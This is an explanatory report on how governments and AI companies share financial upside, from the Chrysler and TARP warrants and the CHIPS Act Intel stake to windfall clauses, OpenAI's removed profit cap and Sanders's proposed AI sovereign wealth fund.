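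Chrysler had no alternative, so the warrants did not deter it. The Treasury would have had to repay the lenders if the company had failed, and one success doesn't prove that the warrants were a fair price for that risk. Chrysler's creditors also bore some of the cost of the rescue, because the law required them to make concessions. The company paid off more than $600 million of debt at 30 cents on the dollar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust*. Its lenders therefore lost at least $420 million, more than the government made on the warrants. Some critics also credited the recovery to limits on Japanese car imports, which would mean that car buyers helped to pay for it.

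Congress required warrants again in the 2008 bank rescue. The Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through its main program and received preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend. Publicly traded banks also gave it warrants on common stock worth 15 percent of the investment. JPMorgan Chase received $25 billion, so its warrants covered $3.75 billion of stock, or 88.4 million shares at $42.42. The bank repaid the $25 billion in June 2009, and that December the Treasury auctioned the warrants for about $950 million.

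Warrants from all the banks in the program brought in about $8 billion, roughly 4 percent of the money invested. Dividends and a profit on Citigroup shares brought in more, and total receipts came to about $227 billion. The public bore the losses at banks that failed, the largest of which was $2.3 billion at CIT, a small-business lender that went bankrupt in 2009.

The method of sale affected what the public received. The panel that oversaw the program for Congress estimated in July 2009 that the first eleven banks to buy back their warrants, in private negotiations, paid only about 66 percent of what the warrants were worth. At an auction, other investors can bid against the bank. Participation is harder to judge, because officials pressed the nine largest banks to take the money in October 2008. Several repaid it within a year, mainly to escape limits on pay and other restrictions.

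### Upside sharing under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. The Commerce Department added a profit share, which it called upside sharing, to the larger grants. Under its first funding notice, in February 2023, a company that received more than $150 million in direct funding had to give the government part of any cash flow or return that exceeded the company's own forecast by more than an agreed threshold. These payments could not total more than 75 percent of the grant.

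Suppose a company receives $1 billion for a factory and forecasts $10 billion of cash flow. It agrees to pay 25 percent of any cash flow above $12 billion, which is 20 percent more than the forecast.

| Actual cash flow | Amount above the threshold | Owed to the government |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | None | None |
| $11.5 billion | None | None |
| $14 billion | $2 billion | $500 million |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $750 million (25% would be $2 billion) |

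The threshold gave companies a reason to forecast honestly. An applicant that wanted a large grant might understate its expected returns to show that it needed help, but a low forecast also lowered the point at which it had to start paying. The cap weakened this incentive, because a company that understated its returns to get $1 billion it did not need could still keep $250 million of it.

The cap also meant that the public could never get back as much as it had given. Any payments would have come years later, after the factories had opened and filled with orders. If a project lost money, there were no profits to share. To protect itself, the public paid in stages as a company reached agreed milestones, and it could cut off or recover money if the company failed to finish.

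These terms do not seem to have driven many companies away. Mark Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in March 2023 that some of the program's conditions were unacceptable, but TSMC accepted a $6.6 billion award the following year. Commerce has since changed how it sets awards, and by August 2026 it had made awards for 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

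### The government's stake in Intel

Intel won the largest award under the CHIPS Act. In November 2024 it signed an agreement for up to $7.8 billion in grants, and it had a separate award to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies under the Secure Enclave program. By June 2025 it had received $2.2 billion. On August 22, 2025, the Trump administration used the rest to buy shares in the company.

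| Term | August 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Money from the CHIPS grant | $5.7 billion |
| Money from Secure Enclave | $3.2 billion |
| Shares | 433.3 million at $20.47, or 9.9% of the company |
| Warrant | About 5% more at $20, for five years, only if Intel's holding in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% |
| Control | No board seat or special information rights; the government votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions |
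| Earlier $2.2 billion | Intel no longer owes any profit share on it, and the government cannot claw it back |

Under the terms Intel announced, the warrant has a different purpose from Chrysler's. It mainly discourages Intel from selling its factories, and it is worth nothing to the public if Intel keeps them.

The government's stake was worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, when Intel's shares closed at a record $140.94, and about $24 billion by November 6 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). At the price of $59.68 reported on December 2 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*), the shares in the agreement were worth $25.9 billion, almost three times the $8.9 billion the government paid. They now make up about 8.2 percent of the company rather than 9.9 percent, because the earlier figure did not count the new shares themselves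 and Intel has issued more since, including 215 million to Nvidia and 242 million sold in August at $95 each.

Under the old agreement, the most Intel could ever have owed in upside sharing was about $5.9 billion, which is 75 percent of $7.8 billion. Financially, the swap looks like a good one for the public. A grant is gone once the government pays it, so the shares are nearly all gain, and the public gave up only the profit share and its right to recover money from an unfinished project. If Intel fails, the government will rank with the other shareholders, behind every creditor, but a grant would have left it little better off.

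The gain is only on paper, because the public receives cash only if Intel resumes dividends, which it suspended in 2024, or the government sells its shares. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a critique of proposals for public stakes in AI developers such as OpenAI, Cameron (2026) argues that a government must choose between the money and the influence that shares bring. That choice matters less at Intel, where the government has already promised to vote with the board. Timing is the greater problem. A sale in June would have raised more than twice as much as one in December, and any sale of 8 percent of a company is likely to push the price down. Employ America, a policy group, proposes in *Evaluating a new tool* that the government plan its exit before it takes equity. The terms Intel announced contain no date or price for selling.

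### Whether the Intel deal was legal

The Chrysler and bank warrants came from rescues that Congress had authorized, but the Intel stake has no such clear authority. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit a shareholder brought on the company's behalf, argues that the CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give grants and loan guarantees but not demand shares, and that the agreement is therefore void. Congress has authorized only a handful of agencies to hold equity, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. The administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and other supply chain laws.

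Paisner also argues that Intel received nothing new in return, since the government was only paying what it had already promised. The argument is strongest for the $850 million that Intel had earned and claimed but not yet received, and for the Secure Enclave money, which still came with all its old obligations. It is weaker for the remaining $4.8 billion or so, because Intel would have had to reach further milestones to get that money, and the agreement released it from them as far as the law allowed.

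The suit also accuses the government of extortion. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), court papers describe a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. When the government itself claimed duress against Bethlehem Steel, it lost partly because it could have commandeered the shipyards. Intel had no comparable power, though it could have refused the deal and sued for its grants.

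The government must vote its large block of shares as the board recommends, and Paisner also argues that this gave the directors a personal reason to approve the agreement. He wants the court to cancel the shares. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that the courts or Congress might find the deal unauthorized or void. A federal judge in Delaware is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

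Even if the shares survive, other companies may doubt that the government will keep to the terms of a signed grant. They could demand more in future grants or not apply at all, though it is too early to measure this effect. Meanwhile, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts thirty announced federal deals involving direct ownership since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Representative Warren Davidson has introduced a bill that would write the practice of taking equity into law, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). If passed, it would answer the objection about authority for future deals, but it would not by itself settle whether Intel agreed freely.

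### One grant on three sets of terms

Suppose the government gives $100 million to a company with 100 million shares, each worth $10, to develop a new product. It could ask for one of three things in return:

- a royalty of 5 percent of the product's sales for ten years
- half of any profit more than 20 percent above a forecast of $300 million, up to $75 million in total, payable at the end of the ten years
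- warrants to buy 10 million new shares at $10, which it uses or sells at the end of the ten years

In the good outcome, the product has sales of $3 billion spread evenly over the ten years and earns $600 million before any payment to the government, and the share price reaches $50 after the new shares are issued. In the bad outcome, sales are $200 million, the product loses $100 million, and the share price falls to $3. The table also discounts the payments to their value at the start, at 5 percent a year, because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today.

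| | Royalty | Profit share | Warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome: public receives | $150 million | $75 million | $400 million |
| Value at the start | $116 million | $46 million | $246 million |
| Gain or loss after the grant | $16 million gain | $54 million loss | $146 million gain |
| Bad outcome: public receives | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Value at the start | $8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
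| Loss after the grant | $92 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Only the royalty pays anything when the product fails, but it takes $10 million from a company that is already losing money. It can also stop worthwhile sales. If an extra unit sells for $100 and costs $97 to make, a $5 royalty turns the company's $3 profit into a $2 loss, so the company will not make the sale unless it can raise the price.

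The profit share avoids that problem, because the company owes nothing until it is doing well. But like the old ceilings on ships and aircraft, it weakens the incentive to control costs. Between $360 million and $510 million of profit, the company keeps only half of every dollar it saves. Above $510 million, it keeps every dollar because its payments have reached the cap. Without the cap, the public would receive $120 million in the good outcome instead of $75 million.

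Warrants don't affect the company's costs or prices, and they give the public by far the most in the good outcome. But their value depends on the stock market, which can move for reasons unrelated to the product. To cover the grant on average, the warrants need about a 41 percent chance of the good outcome, and the royalty needs about 85 percent. The profit share would not cover the grant even if the good outcome were certain. A government may still accept an expected loss, since it usually gives a grant to get a factory or a technology, not to make money.

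The public's return from warrants depends heavily on how many the government asks for. Chrysler's warrants covered stock worth about 16 percent of what it borrowed, and the banks' warrants covered 15 percent of the public investment. At 15 percent, the company in the example would hand over warrants on 1.5 million shares, and the public would receive only $60 million in the good outcome. Coverage at that level was enough for Chrysler and the banks because nearly all of them also repaid the principal. A grant that nobody repays needs far more warrants to break even. The 10 million warrants in the example would give the public about 9 percent of the company, close to the stake the government took in Intel, and a company with other sources of money could well refuse.

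## Windfall clauses and profit caps that AI companies adopt themselves

A company that doesn't need public money can refuse the government's terms, but it can still choose to limit its own gains. A windfall clause is a company's commitment to give away part of any extremely large future profits. A profit cap limits the return its investors may receive. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a cap in 2019 and removed it in 2025, which is some evidence of how long such promises last.

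The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far outperforms people. Under his common good principle, people should develop such AI only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought a company could follow this principle and still pay profits to its shareholders up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, if it shared anything above that with everyone in the world.

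O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea of sharing windfall profits into a contract that a company could sign years before it had any. They set the threshold for a windfall at annual pre-tax profit of about 1 percent of world output. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead defines windfall profits as those a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI.

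The size of a profit is much easier to check than its cause, but a threshold based on size departs from the usual meaning of windfall profit. A company that reached the threshold through efficiency alone would owe as much as a lucky monopolist. A company that relied on public grants would also owe the same as one that risked its own money. The payments would benefit people worldwide, not just the taxpayers who bore the risk.

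O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign a windfall clause to win goodwill, recruit researchers and lower the risk of heavy taxes or nationalization. They cite the Belgian company Union Minière, which made huge profits mining uranium in the Congo while the atomic bomb was under development. Worried about criticism, it offered the colonial government a check in 1946 worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Some American contractors who voluntarily returned wartime profits had similar worries about publicity.

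### The windfall function

The windfall function is the formula for what a company owes. It has brackets like an income tax, but they are set as percentages of world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
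| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Consider one company that earns $600 billion in a year and another that earns $3 trillion.

| | Profit of $600 billion | Profit of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Owed at 1% | $4.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
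| Owed at 20% | Nothing | $360 billion |
| Total owed | $4.8 billion | $370.8 billion |
| Total as a share of profit | 0.8% | 12.4% |

If P is profit and W is world output, a company in the 20 percent bracket owes 0.00009W + 0.2(P − 0.01W). A company in any bracket keeps at least half of each extra dollar of profit, unlike a yard under the old shipbuilding ceilings, which gained nothing from further savings. The thresholds rise as the world economy grows. The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is mainly meant to get signatories used to paying and to create evidence that they intended the promise to be binding.

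The thresholds are so high that the clause might never raise much. In 2018 Apple, the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06 percent of world output. If Anthropic had $450 billion in revenue, the top of PitchBook's range for 2030, and kept a third as profit, it would owe about $300 million at today's world output, or 0.2 percent of its profit.

Under these brackets, several competing companies would also owe far less than one dominant company with the same total earnings. Five companies that earned $1 trillion each would owe $44 billion between them, while a single company that earned $5 trillion would owe about $771 billion. This fits the report's main concern, extreme concentration of wealth, but it would be a poor way to tax a prosperous industry.

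O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would spend the money. They sketched a fund run by experts in health and economics, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a set of teams that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. They also suggested that a company could pay in shares instead of cash, or base its payments on its stock-market value. Market value is harder to manipulate than profit, but a company whose payments depended on it could owe money in a year when it earned nothing.

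### Whether directors may sign

Directors owe duties to shareholders, who might object to giving away a fifth of any profit. O'Keefe and colleagues tested the idea mainly against the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that directors make carefully and without a personal interest. For gifts, judges also ask whether the amount is reasonable, and take some guidance from the federal tax rule that limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10 percent of taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a museum gift amounted to 7 percent or 15 to 17 percent of the company's net income. Without deciding which figure was right, the court approved a settlement that included the gift.

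The $3 trillion company would exceed the 10 percent guide, but the report argues that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it, as with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year in which investors valued the company at $100 million, and he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. The grant would have seemed unreasonable if judged by that gain.

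O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Earnings at that level would oblige it to pay $488 billion a year. They put the expected present cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, using a 10 percent discount rate that they applied by taking 10 percent off for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. A large company could afford either sum. The biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in that year alone, also in 2010 dollars.

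The legal case for a windfall clause weakens as a company becomes more likely to owe money under it. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of earning $3 trillion a year from 2036. By the usual method, the clause would cost it about $157 billion today, a tenth of Anthropic's valuation when it went public. Directors would struggle to justify spending that much on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that time was short because the case weakens in this way. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. That should make a generous clause easier to defend.

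Delaware courts would also generally require a shareholder who wanted to stop the payments to sue within three years of the signing. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder challenged a ten-year charter of seven ships more than three years after the company had agreed to it. The court held that each later payment was a legal obligation, not a new wrong that restarted the three years.

### Holding a company to the promise

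A promise to make a gift is usually not legally enforceable, because the recipient gives nothing in return. A windfall clause could avoid this problem by requiring the organization that will distribute the money to do something for the company in return, such as publicizing its giving. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities once someone has relied on them. Setting up the organization would probably count as reliance, even in states such as California and New York that require proof of it.

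Neither side can withdraw from a contract alone, but the two sides can agree to change it, so it matters who controls the organization that receives the money. If the company's own directors run it, they can release the company from its promise. State attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, but usually nobody else can. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the charity's charter give a third party the right to monitor and sue its managers.

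Profit shifting is easier to prevent inside a corporate group than outside it. The clause could count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them, but could not easily count those of a supplier that is also a large shareholder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), which held a stake in OpenAI worth $135 billion (Obsolete, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). If a company in the 20 percent bracket overpaid such a supplier by $100 billion, its profit would fall by the same amount, the beneficiaries would lose $20 billion, and much of the money would still reach one of the company's owners.

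A signatory could also reduce what it owes by spending money before it counts as profit, for example on training larger models. The incentive would be much weaker than under the excess profits tax of the 1940s, when some deductible spending cost owners 14.5 cents on the dollar. Under a clause with a 20 percent rate, each dollar spent would cost owners 80 cents, before ordinary tax.

According to the report, a company should not be able to avoid paying under the clause by selling the valuable technology to a company that hasn't signed, because the sale price counts as profit. But it could sell early, when the technology looks promising and the price is still below the threshold, or spread the payments over many years so that its profit stays in the 1 percent bracket each year.

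If another company buys the signatory outright, the contract normally passes to the new owner. But the buyer could move the technology into its own businesses, whose profits the clause might not cover. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bind parent companies and affiliates. An existing parent can agree when the company signs, but a later buyer must be made to agree as a condition of the sale.

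Bankruptcy threatens a windfall clause mainly before any windfall arrives. An AI company might run out of money while owning models that later prove very valuable. American bankruptcy courts can approve a sale of assets free of most earlier claims, so the buyer would probably owe nothing under the clause. The charity could file a claim for its loss, but a court would have to estimate that loss. The claim would be nearly worthless because the clause's expected cost was low, which is also what made it lawful to sign. Holding shares instead of a contractual right would not protect the charity, because shareholders are paid last.

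A windfall clause would be hardest to enforce once a signatory had earned a windfall, because the company would then be among the most powerful organizations in the world and could afford any amount of litigation or lobbying. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed requiring the signatory to pay the opposing side's legal fees and give that side's lawyers access to any AI that might help the signatory in court, but they acknowledged that no contract can secure the rule of law.

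### A model of why rivals might join

Few companies would want to promise to give up profits while their rivals kept all of theirs. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argued that competitors could all gain from a clause because it would make their race less dangerous. They extended a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most important parts of life.

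In the model, each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other company gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much a company minds losing.

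Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above its only rival's and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing just under s − 0.2. The rival's expected payoff is then about s − 0.2, compared with 0.5s if it stays behind. The leader keeps its lead only if the rival does no better by overtaking, which limits the leader's safety to 0.4. In general, the limit is the leader's advantage divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

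Suppose both companies pledge two-thirds of the prize to good causes. They value a donated dollar at 75 cents, which Bova and colleagues would call a donation enmity of 0.25.

| | No clause | Two-thirds pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning without a disaster | 1 | 0.83 |
| Value of a rival's winning without a disaster | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Safety level the leader chooses | 0.4 | 1 |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.4 | 0.83 |
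| Rival's expected payoff | 0.2 | 0.67 |

The pledge reduces the gap between winning and losing, so the rival has less to gain by cutting corners, the leader can be fully safe, and both end up better off. In this model, a clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to pay.

Bova and colleagues considered companies that sign early, before anyone knows who will lead, and companies that sign late, once capabilities are public. In their standard case, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, both would sign an early pledge of the entire prize if their donation enmity were at most about 0.4. That limit would be higher with more competitors, closer capabilities or greater hostility, because the race without a deal would be more dangerous.

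With a late clause, the leader in the example would sign if its donation enmity were at most 0.71, but it would want to pledge only two-thirds, the smallest share that makes full safety possible. A company that had already pledged everything would want to reduce its pledge, though it would still prefer the original clause to none. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without a clause has no reason to sign.

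The results depend heavily on how much companies value the donations. If they regarded money given away as lost, the pledge would make winning worthless and nobody would sign. The results also depend on every competitor taking part, the winner paying, and a disaster hurting all of them equally. A company that expected to survive a rival's accident, or a government that thought it had to win, would have different incentives.

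The biggest difficulty in applying the model to the 2020 proposal is the small size of the pledge. Under the illustrative brackets, a company with a $3 trillion profit gives away 12.4 percent of it, which would raise the leader's safety level in the example only from 0.40 to about 0.44. Even a 50 percent pledge would raise it only to 0.70. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to cost companies little enough that they would sign it, but such a clause would do little to slow a race. Shareholders would be much harder to persuade to accept a clause strong enough to slow one.

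### What companies have put in writing

Most written commitments by AI developers are less specific than a windfall clause. The Asilomar principles, which researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook endorsed, call for sharing AI-created prosperity with all of humanity, without specifying an amount. OpenAI's Charter includes a similar principle of broadly distributed benefits.

Google made a more precise promise when it prepared to go public in 2004. It said it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year, as O’Keefe and colleagues noted. This was long before Google bought the AI company DeepMind. A clause that covered only Google DeepMind's accounts would be easy to avoid because it is part of a larger group, so the parent company, Alphabet, would have to sign.

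Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public, but they need not share any particular amount of profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Their gifts could far exceed what the illustrative windfall function would raise from Anthropic in the next few years. But the pledge covers only the founders' own shares, so other shareholders keep their gains.

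### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit had a right to everything above the caps. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, explained that success could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company." *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger thezvi, later quoted him in criticizing the company.

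In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, but confirmed that the profit caps would end. Investors had strong leverage by then, since half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring and the end of the caps. On October 28, 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that the state would not object (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and the change took effect that day.

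Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, compared the three arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2% | About 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, worth $130 billion |
| Profits above the caps | All of them | None | None |
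| Possible extra shares | None | None | A warrant, if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | None | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up a claim on extreme profits in exchange for a much larger share of ordinary ones. OpenAI has not published the caps in full, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the claim was worth. In a hypothetical case, investors and employees could have collected their share of the first $2 trillion the company paid out, and the nonprofit would have received everything above that.

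| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $1.04 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8.04 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

On these assumptions, the exchange favors the nonprofit until payouts reach about $2.6 trillion and costs it more and more after that. The public therefore loses out if OpenAI makes the enormous profits the cap was meant for. The warrant closes some of the gap, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares it covers. To match the old claim in the $10 trillion case, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake to about 80 percent.

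Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant conflicts with the foundation's duty to slow OpenAI down when safety requires it, because the foundation receives extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline. An open-ended warrant would have avoided this conflict.

### Courts, regulators and a share offering

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. He claimed that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had made OpenAI remove its profit caps, according to the Daily Journal, although Not For Private Gain dates their removal to 2025. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give up to $150 billion to the foundation, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the donations had come without conditions.

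On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected the three-year limit to protect a windfall clause from shareholders. In this case, it protected a company from a donor who wanted to enforce the company's original purpose. A better clause would restart the time limit whenever the company changed the terms.

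That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers. They secured 20 commitments, including regular meetings with executives and 21 days' notice of any deal that would narrow the foundation's rights. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that the two boards shared all but one member.

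Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI foundation's safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to new models and that nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign in September that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, which it had promised to do within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI's governance rules protect safety decisions better than the public's share of the money, because directors may weigh shareholders' interests against the mission on commercial questions.

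The OpenAI Foundation has given away little of its wealth so far. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received the stake only in October and has pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, though with no timetable. The legal scholar Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. That status would exempt it from the rule that private foundations generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion.

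A share offering would make the stake easier to turn into cash. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Not For Private Gain calls for written confirmation that the foundation will keep its power to appoint directors after the offering. OpenAI has also supported a public wealth fund and reportedly offered 5 percent of its stock, but neither would restore the caps. Once outside investors have bought shares at prices based on uncapped returns, the company could restore a cap only with their consent or by compensating them.

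## Taxes and public stakes proposed for AI companies

OpenAI's profit cap lasted only as long as the company and its investors wanted it, but a tax doesn't need their consent. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the large AI companies as a tax, while OpenAI, President Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each suggested other ways to share the gains. None of these proposals had become law by October 7, when Cameron described the idea of an AI wealth fund as still circulating.

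### Half of every large AI company

Sanders released the text of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. The bill would give the government half of each AI company through a tax payable only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The company would lose no cash, but an investor who had owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. At Anthropic's November valuation of $1.5 trillion, the government's half would be worth $750 billion.

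A company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales passed $200 million, whether or not it made a profit. The bill covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations, owners of AI data centers, makers of the chips and computers inside them, and makers of robots that use AI. The tax has no brackets, so a company with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing and one with $201 million owes half its shares. If the smaller company is worth $4 billion, another $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion.

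The bill would require Alphabet to split Google DeepMind from Google's search engine before paying. Each AI business would have 90 days to separate from all other businesses, with no shared directors and no joint ventures outside AI. The public would then own half of the AI business only, Broadband Breakfast reported. Read literally, the bill would also bar any company with a business outside AI from holding shares in an AI developer, which would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

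Seven commissioners would manage the public's shares. The President would choose them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for cause. The commissioners would use the shares to elect as many directors as possible to each company's board. Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. Earning a high return is not among their listed goals. When the government took a stake in Intel, by contrast, it agreed to vote with the board.

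Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, but it would have to pass a law each time. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates this twelvefold. Monthly payments of that size would use up the fund in less than two years.

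The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The law review article behind the bill

Sanders proposed the stake after seeing an article by two law professors, according to a New York Times piece by Peter Coy excerpted on TaxProf Blog. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz had argued in 2025 for a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. New technology companies often report losses for years, so an income tax collects little from them until they dominate their markets. A tax paid in shares collects the public's portion at the start, reaches profits earned abroad, and gives the public votes as well as money.

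Bearer-Friend and Polcz left the rate open. They wanted one high enough to give the public a real voice and to compensate creators and displaced workers, but low enough not to drive away much private investment. They did not envision a controlling interest. The 50 percent rate in Sanders's bill goes well beyond what they envisioned, since a single owner with half the votes can block any decision and will usually outvote scattered shareholders. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they nevertheless endorsed the bill as their idea put into practice.

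They also considered what kind of shares the government should receive. A company could issue more of every class it already has, put its AI business into a separate entity and hand over part of that, or create a special class with set rights. Sanders combined the first two. Copying the existing classes would weaken founders who keep control through shares with extra votes. If a company had 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders held 10 million special shares with ten votes each, the tax would cut the founders' share of the votes from 53 percent to 26 percent.

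Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered giving the shares directly to citizens. People would see the benefit more clearly, but millions of small shareholders would have little influence over a company, so a public fund is better for exercising control.

### A voluntary stake in OpenAI

In April, OpenAI published its own proposals in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory." They include a national fund seeded partly by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the fund would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, and that the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

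By June the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI, though the details were unsettled (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). On July 2, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) put the proposed stake at 5% and described the talks as early. *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* (Windfall Trust) described the President as considering shares from leading AI companies more generally.

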